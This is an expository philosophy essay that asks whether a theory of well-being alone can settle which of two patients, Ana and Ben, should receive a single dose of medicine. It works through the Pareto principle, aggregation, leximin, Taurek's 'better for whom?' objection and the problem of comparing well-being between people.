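# Well-being, fairness and the choice of whom to save, for people and for machines

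## What a theory of well-being is, and the case of two people and one dose

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A theory of well-being is an account of which things make a life better or worse for that person and, if the theory is complete, why those things and not others. Philosophers have argued over the subject since Plato, partly for its own sake and partly because almost every moral view gives people's well-being some weight. Suppose a rescuer has one dose of medicine and two dying patients, either of whom would have a better life with it. Is a true theory of well-being enough to settle whom to save, or does the rescuer need a further principle, such as one for adding up well-being across people or one for treating them fairly?

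### What "good for" means

Well-being is mainly about what is good *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good *for* the painting, though looking at it may be good for a visitor. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it may or may not be good for the giver.

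Philosophers use the terms "good simpliciter" and "impersonal good" for goodness that is not goodness for anyone in particular. It usually goes along with well-being, since it is usually a good thing when something good happens to somebody. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, distinguishes the two by suggesting that some people may deserve to be badly off. If so, whatever makes such a person's life worse for him makes the world better. Readers can grasp the distinction by understanding this claim, even if they don't believe that anyone deserves to be badly off.

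Theories of well-being are also about what is good for a person in itself, rather than for its effects. Psychologists may find that married people who exercise and see their friends tend to do well. As Heathwood points out, this finding is about causes and leaves open what "doing well" is. Medicine is an instrumental good, valuable to a patient only for the life it makes possible, and philosophers ask what is worth having in that life.

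T. M. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, distinguishes a person's well-being from her material conditions, from how her life feels from the inside, from how admirable it is, and from whether it is the life to choose, all things considered. Someone who drops a cherished ambition to help his family may live an admirable life, well worth choosing, with more joy and less stress than the life he gave up. It can still be a worse life for him, because he never accomplished what he otherwise would have.

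Whom we should rescue can also depend on whether we compare how well people are doing now or how well their lives go as a whole. A patient in agony this afternoon may have had a wonderful life. In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2024) compares people's lifetime well-being, and from here on "well-being" will mean lifetime well-being.

### What each kind of theory counts as a benefit

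In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three kinds. This classification is now standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* argues against it and offers a more expansive one. An example that helps to tell the three kinds apart is a woman who never finds out that her supposed friends secretly despise her.

Hedonists count pleasure as the only benefit and pain as the only harm. They use both words broadly, so pleasure includes the enjoyment of a proof or a tragedy. In the simplest version, the value of an episode depends on its intensity and duration, and a life is as good as its balance of pleasure over pain. Friendship and knowledge benefit people because people enjoy them, so the woman with false friends loses nothing if the deception never changes how anything feels to her. Parfit also describes a variant, preference-hedonism,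 in which the more someone wants to be having an experience, the better it is for her. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. On this variant, refusing them made his life go better.

According to desire theories, a person benefits when the world is the way she wants it to be, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out. The versions differ over which desires count. The unrestricted version counts all of them. Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger, strongly wanting the stranger to recover, and never learning that the stranger did. On this version, the recovery is good for Parfit. The version he calls the Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. Other versions count the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, or her global preferences, which are about her life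 as a whole or some large part of it. The woman with false friends presumably wants real ones, and if she does, she is worse off for not having them.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not people want them. Parfit's sample list of goods includes moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. The bads include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. Pleasure can also be on the list of goods. On this view, the deception itself harms the woman, whatever she wants. A desire theorist thinks deception is bad for her because she does not want it, while a list theorist thinks people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them.

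The three kinds of theory differ more on unusual cases than on ordinary ones. Moorhouse, Plant and Houlden (2020) observe in *Introduction to the Philosophy of Well-Being* that someone happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on any plausible theory. Adler stays neutral among the theories, requiring only that the true one let us compare levels (this person is better off than that one) and differences (this gain is bigger than that gain). With both kinds of comparison, we can describe a rescue in numbers.

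### Ana, Ben and the dose

Ana and Ben have the same fatal illness. A rescuer has one dose of the cure, and half a dose saves nobody. An *outcome* is a complete description of how things turn out for everyone a choice affects. There are three outcomes in this case, since the rescuer can save Ana, save Ben, or pour the medicine away and let both die.

| Outcome | Ana's lifetime well-being | Ben's lifetime well-being |
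|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the dose | 70 | 20 |
| Ben gets the dose | 30 | 40 |
| Nobody gets it | 30 | 20 |

A well-being measure, as Adler and Decancq (2021) use the term in *Well-Being Measurement*, turns an outcome into a list of numbers, one per person. The list is (Ana 70, Ben 20) if Ana gets the dose and (Ana 30, Ben 40) if Ben gets it. The numbers cover a whole life, and both patients have already lived part of theirs, so neither falls to zero without the cure. Ana would gain 70 − 30 = 40 from the dose, and Ben would gain 40 − 20 = 20. The numbers are chosen to make the choice difficult, since Ana would gain more but Ben would be worse off without the dose than Ana would.

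A *ranking* puts outcomes in order from better to worse. It may contain ties, and it may have gaps, where neither of two outcomes is better but they are not equally good. It can't contain a cycle, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The least controversial principle for building a ranking is the *Pareto principle*, which economists and philosophers share. Under this principle, one outcome is better than another if it is better for at least one person and at least as good for everyone else. Let *w*ᵢ(*x*) be the well-being of person *i* in outcome *x*. Then *x* is better than *y* if *w*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *w*ᵢ(*y*) for every person *i*, and *w*ᵢ(*x*) > *w*ᵢ(*y*) for at least one.

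This principle rules out pouring the medicine away. Giving it to Ana is better for Ana than wasting it (70 against 30) and no different for Ben (20 against 20). Likewise, giving it to Ben is better for Ben than wasting it and no different for Ana. But the principle does not rank the two rescues against each other, because each is better for one patient and worse for the other. Such a case is an *interpersonal conflict*.

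The wording of the principle needs some care. Many writers shorten it to "better for someone and worse for no one", and with numbers on a single scale that comes to the same thing. It stops doing so if some lives are neither better nor worse than each other and yet not equally good. Brian Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto*, argues that the short wording then leads to circles, and a small example shows how. Take a painter's life, the same painter's life with a slightly higher income, and a doctor's life that is neither better nor worse than either of them. Give three people these lives in three different arrangements:

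- *x*: richer painter, doctor, painter
- *y*: painter, richer painter, doctor
- *z*: doctor, painter, richer painter

Moving from *y* to *x* is better for the first person, moving from *z* to *y* is better for the second, and moving from *x* to *z* is better for the third. None of these moves is worse for either of the other two people. So on the short wording, *x* is better than *y*, *y* is better than *z*, and *z* is better than *x*. The wording "at least as good for everyone else" rules out all three steps.

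Ana and Ben's case avoids that trouble because we have put both of their lives on one scale, which is a large assumption. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* says that such numbers are supposed to allow comparisons between people as well as within a life, so if Ana's number is higher than Ben's, Ana should be better off than Ben. Suppose we multiplied all of Ben's numbers by three, giving him 60 without the dose and 120 with it. He would still be better off cured, and nothing about his life would have changed, but his gain would now be 60 and would look bigger than Ana's. So "Ana gains twice as much" is meaningful only if a unit of well-being is the same size for both of them. We have stipulated that here, but it needs its own defence.

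Some further stipulations exclude other moral considerations. The rescuer is a stranger to both patients and has promised them nothing. Neither patient owns the dose, has any right to it, or is to blame for being ill. Who recovers makes no difference to how well anyone else's life goes. Real rescues are seldom this simple, but if Ana had paid for the medicine, or Ben were the rescuer's brother, the rescuer would have an obvious reason to favor that patient, and it would have little to do with how well anyone's life goes.

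Two variants change the stakes. In the *equal-stakes* case, each patient would have 30 without the dose and 60 with it, so the choice is between (Ana 60, Ben 30) and (Ana 30, Ben 60). Chappell and Meissner (2023) discuss a similar case in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, in which Connie has enough anti-venom to save only one of two poison victims. Total well-being is the same whichever she saves, and she is as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Most people feel something has gone wrong with Connie, even if they can't fault what she does.

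In the *one-against-five* case, one patient needs the whole dose and five others each need only a fifth of it. All six would have 30 without the medicine and 60 with it. Philosophers have disputed whether the five should have it, though the answer may seem obvious. John Taurek denied that helping more people is in itself a reason to help them, and Parfit replied to him in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978).

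### Three questions that run together

Three questions are easy to confuse: what makes a life good for the person living it, whether Ana would gain more than Ben, and whom the rescuer ought to save. Each step from "this would be better for Ana" to "this would do more good" to "this is what the rescuer should do" changes the subject. People who agree on the first two questions can still disagree on the third.

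Michael Plant (2019), in *The measurement of wellbeing*, has a homely comparison for part of this. Two people are looking at a pair of oddly shaped jars and trying to tell which holds more water. They may find it hard, but they are trying to get a fact right. If one of them adds that the best jar is the one that holds the most, that is a judgement of a different sort. In the same way, once we have agreed on what well-being is, which of two outcomes raises it more is a matter of fact, whereas how to combine different people's well-being into an overall value is a moral question. (Plant is optimistic about how far surveys can establish the facts. The distinction survives even if that optimism is misplaced.)

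People can therefore disagree about the rescue because they disagree about well-being or about the rule for whom to save. Suppose Ana would spend her extra years contentedly among the false friends described earlier. A hedonist and a list theorist will put different numbers in her column, so they might recommend different rescues even if they follow the same rule. Or suppose two bystanders accept every number in the table, but one says that Ana should have the dose because she gains more, and the other that Ben should have it because he is worse off. No further detail about pleasure, desire or friendship will resolve their disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar point about paternalism: one can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and also hold that nobody may interfere with how they live.

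Scanlon thinks no single notion of well-being fills all three roles commonly assigned to it: guiding a person's own choices, guiding what a friend or parent promotes for her sake, and determining how her interests count in moral argument. He thinks moral argument mostly uses measures that already include moral ideas. John Rawls's "primary goods", for example, such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, measure what a society's basic institutions are responsible for providing. Two people could have equal shares of them while one has a much happier and more successful life. The 70 and 20 in the table are meant to measure how well a life goes for the person living it. Whether a rescuer should use that measure is then part of the question of whom to save, and a theory of well-being can't settle it alone.

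There are three candidate answers to that last question. The first is that well-being alone settles it, so the true theory and the facts about Ana and Ben determine whom to save without any extra principle. The second is that aggregation settles it, so the rescuer needs a rule for combining the well-being of several people into a single verdict. The best-known rule is the utilitarian one, which is to choose the outcome with the greatest sum. Other rules give extra weight to people who are worse off. The third answer is that fairness settles it. Ana and Ben each have a *claim* to the dose, meaning a reason to benefit them that is owed to them, and the rescuer has to treat those claims fairly, whatever the effect on the total. The philosopher John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, rather than maximising anything. When a dose can't be divided,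 a lottery can at least share out the chances of getting it.

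## Why "better for her" and "better for him" do not yet say which outcome is better

A rescuer could know the true theory of well-being and every fact about Ana and Ben, and still not know which rescue would have the better outcome. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A theory of well-being, together with the facts, ranks outcomes for each person separately.
2. In an interpersonal conflict, one outcome is higher in one person's ranking and lower in another's.
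3. The Pareto principle applies only when one outcome is at least as good as the other for everyone, so it does not apply to a conflict.
4. A theory of well-being contains no principle for ranking outcomes overall.

So anyone who thinks one of two conflicting outcomes is better must be relying on a premise from outside the theory of well-being.

Ana and Ben each rank their own rescue first. The Pareto principle rules out wasting the dose, but it doesn't settle which of them to save. Muñoz (2022) writes in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* that the principle "goes quiet" when a rescuer must trade some people's lives against others', so we can call this the *silence argument*.

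### Testing the premises

A theory of well-being may provide more than the first premise includes. If the numbers in the table are on a shared scale, we can also conclude from them that Ana would gain more than Ben. But to conclude that it would be better if Ana got the dose, we need to add that the outcome with the bigger gain is better, and people who favor the worse-off patient deny that.

The third premise is true by the wording of the Pareto principle, but someone might propose a stronger wording. Muñoz considers a rule he calls Pareto Extension, under which one outcome is better than another if *and only if* it is better for someone and worse for no one. Under this rule, neither rescue is better in the case of Ana and Ben. But "and only if" adds a substantive claim, that nothing besides unanimity can make an outcome better. This claim is no more a part of hedonism or a desire theory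 than an instruction to add up the numbers would be. The claim is also hard to accept for all cases. If Ana stood to gain forty years and Ben one pleasant afternoon, neither outcome would be better under Pareto Extension, even then. Muñoz offers the rule only for cases in which the harms are of similar size and nobody's rights are at stake.

To test the fourth premise, we can try to build two complete rankings that fit everything in the table and disagree about the rescue.

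| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| By total well-being | Ana gets the dose (90) | Ben gets it (70) | Nobody gets it (50) |
| By the worst-off person, then the next worst-off | Ben gets the dose (30, then 40) | Ana gets it (20, then 70) | Nobody gets it (20, then 30) |

Both rankings use the same numbers for Ana and Ben, and both obey the Pareto principle, since each puts the wasted dose last. Someone can accept the numbers and the principle and use either ranking without contradicting herself, so the two together don't imply that saving Ana is better or that saving Ben is. The premise therefore holds, at least for theories of well-being as philosophers usually state them.

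Even the Pareto principle goes beyond a theory of well-being. It moves from a claim about two people, that an outcome is better for Ben and no different for Ana, to the claim that the outcome is better. Someone who thinks Ben deserves to be badly off could accept the first claim and reject the second. Muñoz describes two ways to get from the first to the second. One is to hold that an outcome is better because it contains more well-being, no matter whose. The other is to start from concern for particular people: if using the dose rather than wasting it makes a difference only to Ben, then whoever cares about Ben will prefer that he get it. This second approach takes us no further than the Pareto principle, because when Ana's and Ben's interests conflict, concern for Ana favors one rescue and concern for Ben favors the other.

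### If pleasure is the same stuff in everyone

Hedonists may think they can avoid the argument, since they take Ana's pleasure to be the same kind of thing as Ben's. If the dose would give Ana more pleasure than it would give Ben, they may conclude that the outcome in which she gets it is better, and not just better for her.

Some people object that pleasures and pains in different lives can't be added together. C. S. Lewis wrote that if two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity *x*, nobody is suffering 2*x*, so there is no such thing as a sum of suffering. Parfit thinks this is a mistake. Everyone understands the claim that fifty minor headaches in one life might involve more suffering than a single migraine, and Parfit says the claim means the same thing when the fifty headaches belong to fifty people. But he distinguishes the factual claim that there would be more suffering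 from the moral claim that it would matter more, and suspects that Lewis conflated them. The hedonist reply also conflates them, but in the other direction, by moving from the claim that there would be more pleasure if Ana lives to the claim that it would be better if she lives.

The missing premise is roughly that what is good for someone is good to promote, and the more of it the better. A hedonist can reject the first half by being an egoist. She thinks pleasure is what makes anyone's life go well, but she pursues only her own. That may be a bad way to live, but it isn't a mistake about well-being. Tenenbaum's *Good and Good For* makes a related point about classical utilitarianism, which defines what is best for a person as her greatest happiness and the general good as the sum of everyone's happiness. These definitions alone don't settle which she should pursue when the two conflict.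 Henry Sidgwick, who was both a hedonist and a utilitarian, thought that reason could not settle it either.

A hedonist can also accept that pleasure is good to promote but reject "the more of it the better". Even if every number in the table stands for pleasure, a hedonist can accept either of the rankings above, by adding up the pleasure or by attending first to whoever has least.

### If a just person loses nothing by giving way

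Another way to escape the argument is to deny that the conflicts are real. According to some philosophers, a person's good includes acting well, so someone who makes a just sacrifice isn't really worse off. As Tenenbaum reports, Joseph Raz considers a man who endures great deprivation to bring medical help to the victims of an epidemic. Raz thinks the man's life is "no less successful, rewarding, or accomplished" for it. Suppose justice requires that Ana get the dose. If Ben loses nothing by letting her have it, saving Ana is better for her and no worse for him, so the Pareto principle favors saving her after all.

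But we would have to know that justice requires Ana to have it before we could fill in Ben's column, and that is more or less what the rescuer was trying to find out. If justice favored Ben instead, Ana would lose nothing. So a moralised theory of well-being can remove the conflict only if we have already settled who should give way.

The reply also has trouble with the person who dies. The rescuer holds the dose, and Ben may be unconscious. Whether Ben gets the dose and lives or goes without it and dies, he has done nothing wrong. His virtue is the same either way, so it can't make up for the difference between living and dying. Even if Ben is awake and tells the rescuer to save Ana, he is equally generous whether he dies that night or a second dose arrives in time to save him, and surviving is much better for him.

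Most philosophers in this tradition would agree. Aristotle held that a good life needs external goods as well as virtue, and presumably one must be alive to have any of them. The conflict disappears only if nothing but virtue ever benefits anyone, as the ancient Stoics held. On that view, the medicine would do neither Ana nor Ben any good, because living would be no better for either of them than dying.

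Tenenbaum gives an example of a freely chosen sacrifice that still poses a problem for the reply. Teresa gives up a stellar career in music to help the poor. She has just broken many bones rescuing some children from a cave, and there is no treatment for her pain. It would be bizarre for a friend to congratulate her on how well things are going for her. She chose rightly, and her life is admirable and full of meaning, but we call her choice a sacrifice because it was not good *for her*. An Aristotelian can admit that Teresa's pain keeps her from flourishing, but if he thinks she chose her own good, he can't easily say that she would have been better off staying home.

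### If "good for" only tells us where the good is

G. E. Moore, in the early twentieth century, and more recently Donald Regan offered a more radical reply. As Tenenbaum states their view, something is good for a person if and only if it is good and it occurs in her life. On this view, there is only one kind of goodness, and "for Ana" specifies only whose life it occurs in. If they are right, the silence argument rests on a false distinction between goodness for a person and goodness simpliciter. Once we know how much good would occur in Ana's life and in Ben's, we already know about goodness simpliciter.

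Tenenbaum thinks that the view is plausible only if the goods are experiences. Imagine that beautiful singing is good in itself, and that a deaf man with a beautiful voice sometimes sings, though it hurts his throat. The singing occurs in his life but does nothing for him. The example would not count against the view if we said instead that the good thing is *hearing* beautiful singing.

A more serious problem for Moore's view is that where a good occurs doesn't matter much. Why should Teresa care more that a good occurs in her own life than that it occurs in the southwest corner of San Antonio? If she has no reason to, it is hard to see why her pain is a sacrifice, since she has brought about much more good than bad and should be delighted with the result. Moore's view also makes it hard to understand what people deserve. In an example Tenenbaum takes from the film *Body Heat*, Matty murders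 her rich husband, frames a man named Ned, and leaves for a tropical paradise while Ned spends his life in prison. Most of us think that Matty shouldn't be doing so well. But if "good for Matty" just means "good, and located in Matty's life", why should the location make it worse? Moore's followers could say it is a basic fact that goods are worse in bad people's lives. Tenenbaum doesn't object to basic facts, but he counts it against a theory if it has to posit one where there seemed to be an obvious explanation.

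Suppose that Moore is right anyway. Saving Ana would result in 70 units of good in her life and 20 in Ben's, while saving Ben would result in 30 in hers and 40 in his. We can add these up and conclude that saving Ana is better, but that assumes the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and Moore himself denied that it had to be. Someone could agree with him about what "good for" means and still think that a more even spread makes the whole better. So if Moore's view is true, the theory of well-being is part of a larger theory of goodness, and we would need the rest of that larger theory to choose between Ana and Ben.

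### Better for whom?

Other philosophers, by contrast, find "better for Ana" and "better for Ben" clear, but doubt that "better" on its own has any further meaning.

Geach argues in *Good and Evil* that a thing can be good or bad only as a member of some kind, such as a good car or a bad knife. Suppose you can see that a distant object is red, and a color-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together you can work out that it is a red car. But you couldn't find out that it was a *good* car by pooling the information that it was good and that it was a car. "Good" is more like "big" in "big flea", since a big flea isn't a big animal. "Event" is too empty a noun to supply a standard. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted to be worshipped as a god, but Geach thinks it senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad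 event. "Outcome" seems at least as empty as "event".

Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the point into an argument against consequentialism, the view that we ought to bring about as much good as we can. As Almotahari and Hosein (2014) explain in *Is anything just plain good?*, she notes that a good tennis player who also plays chess may not be a good chess player. If being a good tennis player meant being good and being a tennis player, that person would be a good chess player too. She infers that there is no such property as being good, and so no goodness for consequentialists to maximise.

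Critics answer that a word can have two uses. Someone can be a famous stamp collector without being famous, but Muhammad Ali was just plain famous. And if English really has no word for plain goodness, philosophers can invent one. Almotahari and Hosein offer an argument meant to avoid these objections. If plain goodness existed, we could think about it. If we could think about it, we could express it by saying "pleasure is good". And if we could do that, we could also use "good" in the same sense before a noun, as in "a good car", which we can't. A defender of plain goodness should probably reject the last step, because some English adjectives work on their own but not before a noun. We can say "the child is asleep" but not "an asleep child".

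As Scheffler (1985) describes it, Philippa Foot's "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985) questions the view that we should first rank overall states of affairs from an impersonal standpoint, then count as right whichever act produces the best one. She admitted that this view had a "spellbinding force". In Voorhoeve's interview with her, *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), she recalls that talk of "the best state of affairs" gave her no secure starting point, and that she made more progress once she thought about virtues and vices. Voorhoeve explains that she wanted to return such phrases to their everyday use of describing what a benevolent person should want. A benevolent person wants Ana to live and wants Ben to live, but it doesn't follow that there is some further thing, the best outcome, that she wants more than either.

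Richard Kraut reaches a similar position in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), though he criticizes the argument from grammar. He argues that plain goodness is redundant, because what is good for people already gives us our reasons.

John Taurek brought this kind of doubt to rescues. In Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), a man named David owns a drug that he needs in order to survive, and five strangers could live if he gave it up. Someone tells him that their deaths would be a worse thing than his. "Worse for whom?" David might ask. It would be worse for each of them and better for him. Taurek won't call either outcome worse without explaining for whom, or relative to what purpose, it is worse. (He would toss a coin, and whether the number of strangers should have changed his mind is a separate dispute.)

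He refuses because calling an outcome worse, period, implies that everyone ought to prefer the alternative, and that anyone who doesn't has a moral shortcoming. Calling it worse *for Ben* doesn't commit anyone to that preference. If saving Ana would be better, period, then Ben would have a moral shortcoming for hoping that the rescuer saves him instead, which seems a harsh judgment of a dying man who wants to live.

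*Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of teaching notes, connects this to what charity is. In a museum fire, we might save five paintings rather than one because each is valuable and five are worth more. But when we act charitably, according to Taurek, we take the point of view of the person we are helping. We are moved by what Ben would lose rather than by what the world would lose without him.

### What a stranger should prefer

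Parfit had two replies to Taurek. One is that a person can blamelessly prefer the worse outcome if the better one would mean too great a loss for him. Ben could agree that it would be better if Ana got the dose and still, without being at fault, hope to get it himself. This seems right, and it greatly weakens Taurek's argument about moral shortcomings.

The other reply concerns outcomes that are bad for everybody. Taurek appears to assume that, special obligations aside, our only moral reason to prevent an outcome is that it would be worse than the alternative. Parfit points out that if no outcome is ever simply worse, we have no such reason to prevent anything, even an outcome that is worse for everyone. The rescuer would then have no such reason not to pour the medicine down the sink. Muñoz answers on Taurek's behalf that the reason can come from concern for the individuals. The rescuer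 shouldn't waste the dose because Ana or Ben could live if she used it. But then Taurek has to give up the assumption that moral reasons come only from comparing outcomes.

The best answer to "better for whom?" may be to explain "better" in terms of preference. On this account, one outcome is better than another if an impartial and well-meaning stranger ought to prefer it. This definition doesn't depend on a mysterious property or on the grammar of adjectives, and it is close to things that Foot and Taurek both say about how such phrases work. In an easy case, any stranger should prefer Ben's recovery to the waste of the dose. Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* present an argument from Frances Kamm in which Jim's headache goes away whenever Joe's begins, and vice versa. Each change is better for one man and worse for the other, but a bystander could still judge that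 things are just as bad overall as before, which is a judgement about the outcome.

So the question "which outcome is better?" does seem to make sense, and the rescuer, an impartial and well-meaning stranger, has to answer it. She can't work out from the definition or from either patient's ranking whether she should prefer Ana's living to Ben's.

### Sacrifice and the way things look

Tenenbaum thinks that "good for" derives from good simpliciter, but not in Moore's way. He wants to explain why what is good for us still attracts us even when we know that something else is better. In one of his examples, Marshall thinks he has a duty to invite his dull grandmother to dinner. He calls her, ready to cook, but hopes she'll say no. In another, a woman named Paris inherits a fortune from a young relative she never met. Her friends can sensibly tell her how lucky she is, though an impartial observer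 would see only that a man had died and his money had gone to someone else.

The difficulty is that four claims look plausible and can't all be true:

- "Good" and "good for" both express genuine evaluations.
- They sometimes favor different options, all things considered.
- Each of them implies what a person ought to do, all things considered.
- It is never true that a person ought to do two incompatible things.

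Together, these claims would mean that Teresa ought to rescue the children and also ought to go home. Tenenbaum rejects the first claim. He argues that "good for" describes how good things *look* from someone's point of view. More exactly, something is good for a person if it persistently contributes to making the actual state of affairs appear better to her than it otherwise would.

His model is an optical illusion, the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two lines of the same length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. This illusion is harmless, because nobody who has measured the lines is tempted to believe they are unequal. With other illusions, we are still tempted to believe what we know is false. Tenenbaum, for example, doesn't believe in jinxes but still feels compelled to say something cautious when people tell him that his team will win the World Cup.

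Pain is supposed to be like the jinx. Jerzy goes without anesthesia at the dentist so that he can spend the money on his sick wife. He is sure he is doing the right thing, but throughout the procedure it seems to him that nothing could be worse. Paula, by contrast, gives up her morning run for a chance at a better job. She may regret the lost run, but she isn't in any danger of skipping work to go running. According to Tenenbaum, Teresa's life is going badly for her because her pain keeps making things look bad, however certain she is that she did what was best, while Matty's is going well because everything looks fine to her. Matty knows the facts but is wrong about their value, so she lives in a kind of fool's paradise.

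This explains temptation and regret better than Moore's view does, but it fits death less well. If Ben dies, nothing appears to him any more, so his death can't persistently make things look worse to him. Tenenbaum does say that we should consider how things would look to a person if he learned the truth, which helps with the mathematician who dies happy about a faulty proof. But Ben can't learn anything once he is dead. The theory also leaves little room for objective lists. Tenenbaum regards these as theories of good simpliciter that allow what is good to differ from person to person, not as rival accounts of what he means by "good for".

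If the appearance view is correct, it supports the silence argument. "Better for Ana" and "better for Ben" describe how the same two outcomes look from two perspectives, and they look different from each. To find out which outcome *is* better, we have to ask about goodness itself. Tenenbaum's account doesn't answer that question, since it is compatible with both utilitarianism and the Kantian theory he prefers.

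### With good simpliciter and without it

If some outcomes are better than others, and not just better for someone, the rescuer needs a theory of what makes them better. The theory has to cover whether anything matters besides how well people's lives go, such as what they deserve, and how to weigh one person's gain against another's. Even when she knows which outcome is better, she needs a reason to think she should bring it about.

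Suppose instead that Geach and his allies are right, and there is no such thing as the better outcome. The rescuer must still decide who gets the medicine. She has reason not to waste it, because either patient could live, but she can't choose Ana on the ground that the outcome would be better. She will have to think about what a just or benevolent person would do, or what she owes to each patient. Well-being may matter here, since perhaps the patient with more at stake has the stronger claim, or perhaps the patient whose life has gone worse does. From a theory of well-being she can learn, at most, that Ana would gain more and that Ben is worse off, but not which of these facts should decide the matter. Both facts also depend on being able to compare one person's life with another's.

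## Whether one person's loss can be compared with another's

"Ana would gain more" and "Ben is worse off" both compare the two patients, but the first compares *differences* in well-being and the second compares *levels*. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, call comparisons of differences "unit comparisons". We can make one kind of comparison without being able to make the other. A healthy man with a good job is surely better off than a homeless man with pneumonia, but we may not know which of them would gain more from learning the piano.

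### What each rule needs to know

A utilitarian, who adds up well-being, needs to compare only how much each person would gain or lose. Suppose we had underestimated Ben's well-being by 100 points, so that he has 120 without the dose and 140 with it. The total is then 190 if Ana gets the dose and 170 if Ben does. Giving it to Ana is still better by 20 points, although Ben is better off than she is either way.

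Leximin, the rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off, requires comparing only people's levels of well-being. Suppose the 40 in the original numbers from the two rescues (20, 30, 40, 70) becomes 65. The order hasn't changed, so Ben still gets the dose under leximin, because the worst-off person has 30 if he gets it and 20 if Ana does. But the total is now also higher if Ben gets it, by 95 to 90. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to gains by people who are badly off, need to compare both levels and gains. The Pareto principle requires neither comparison between people, because it involves comparing each person's well-being only with her own in the other outcome.

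If we don't know how big Ben's unit is compared with Ana's, we lose both kinds at once. Earlier we tripled Ben's numbers and saw his gain overtake hers. The verdicts move too:

| Ben's numbers multiplied by | Ana gets the dose (Ana, Ben) | Ben gets the dose (Ana, Ben) | Larger total | Better for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 20 | 30, 40 | Save Ana (90 to 70) | Save Ben (30 to 20) |
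| 1.8 | 70, 36 | 30, 72 | Save Ana (106 to 102) | Save Ana (36 to 30) |
| 3 | 70, 60 | 30, 120 | Save Ben (150 to 130) | Save Ana (60 to 30) |

On the original scale, leximin selects Ben and the total selects Ana. Leximin switches to Ana once the multiplier reaches 1.5, and the total switches to Ben once it passes 2. The two rules agree on Ana between those points, but on the tripled scale they disagree again, with their original choices reversed. So until we fix the size of Ben's unit, we can't tell which patient either rule recommends, or even whether they disagree.

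Ben's preferences don't determine the scale for measuring his well-being. Economists usually measure a person's preferences by asking about gambles. If dying now counts as 20 for Ben and a full cure as 40, and he is indifferent between some middling life and a coin toss between those two outcomes, then the middling life is halfway between them, at 30. Tripling the numbers gives 60, 90 and 120, but the middling life is still halfway, and every choice Ben would make is the same on both scales.

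### What nobody can check

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) thought that no evidence could settle whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. He was criticising a popular argument for redistribution. People value an extra pound less as their income rises, the argument went, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor man must raise total satisfaction. Robbins accepted the premise as a claim about each person taken separately, but denied that it allowed any comparison between people. If we disagree about what A prefers, we can ask him or watch what he does. But suppose we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and asking them might not help, because each might insist that he gets more.

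Robbins accepted that if a visitor from another civilization told us that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste, we could laugh or get angry, but we couldn't show that he was wrong. Robbins was happy to treat everyone as having an equal capacity for satisfaction, because societies that assume otherwise tend to be unstable, and objected only to calling that assumption science.

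Most economists came round to his side, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Even Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, had a moment of doubt. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens with Bentham's remark that one might as well add twenty apples to twenty pears as add one man's happiness to another's. (One can add apples to pears by weight, of course. The trouble is to find the scales.)

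But I doubt anyone fully believes Robbins's conclusion. By his test we couldn't say that a man with a crushed leg is suffering more than a man with an itch. Greaves and Lederman take it as given that some comparisons are true, for example that either of them is better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was, and that a child who gets a mosquito net gains more than the donor loses by giving up five dollars. Perhaps Robbins showed that such claims can't be tested in the way that claims about what people buy can, but it doesn't follow that there are no facts that could make them true.

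Being sure about these extreme cases doesn't justify a comparison as precise as 40 against 20, but we may not need that much precision. The total favors Ana unless Ben's unit is more than twice the size of hers, so someone who adds up well-being only has to rule that out.

### What pleasure, a list or a preference can supply

How much we can compare depends on what well-being is. Comparison seems easiest for hedonists. If two people's brains are in the same state, they are presumably enjoying themselves equally, and Greaves and Lederman accept that hedonists can make comparisons on this basis. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1997) wants economists to return to the concept of happiness, and he defends measuring it in amounts and comparing it between people.

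A hedonist who compares amounts of pleasure must say what those are amounts of. Parfit denied that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, hearing music, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy have any distinctive quality in common. He agreed with preference-hedonists that what they share is that we want them. If he was right, comparing Ana's pleasure with Ben's means comparing how strongly each of them wants something, so the hedonist faces the same problem as the desire theorist.

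Objective-list theorists can look at people's circumstances instead. If Ana has better friends, more knowledge and greater achievements than Ben, they can conclude that she is better off without comparing their mental states. If she has more knowledge but he has better friends, they need to weight these goods. Scanlon doubts that any general theory will provide the weights, because how much enjoyment matters relative to success depends on a person's particular goals and situation. So objective-list theorists can confidently compare levels of well-being when one person is ahead on everything, but they can make few comparisons of differences.

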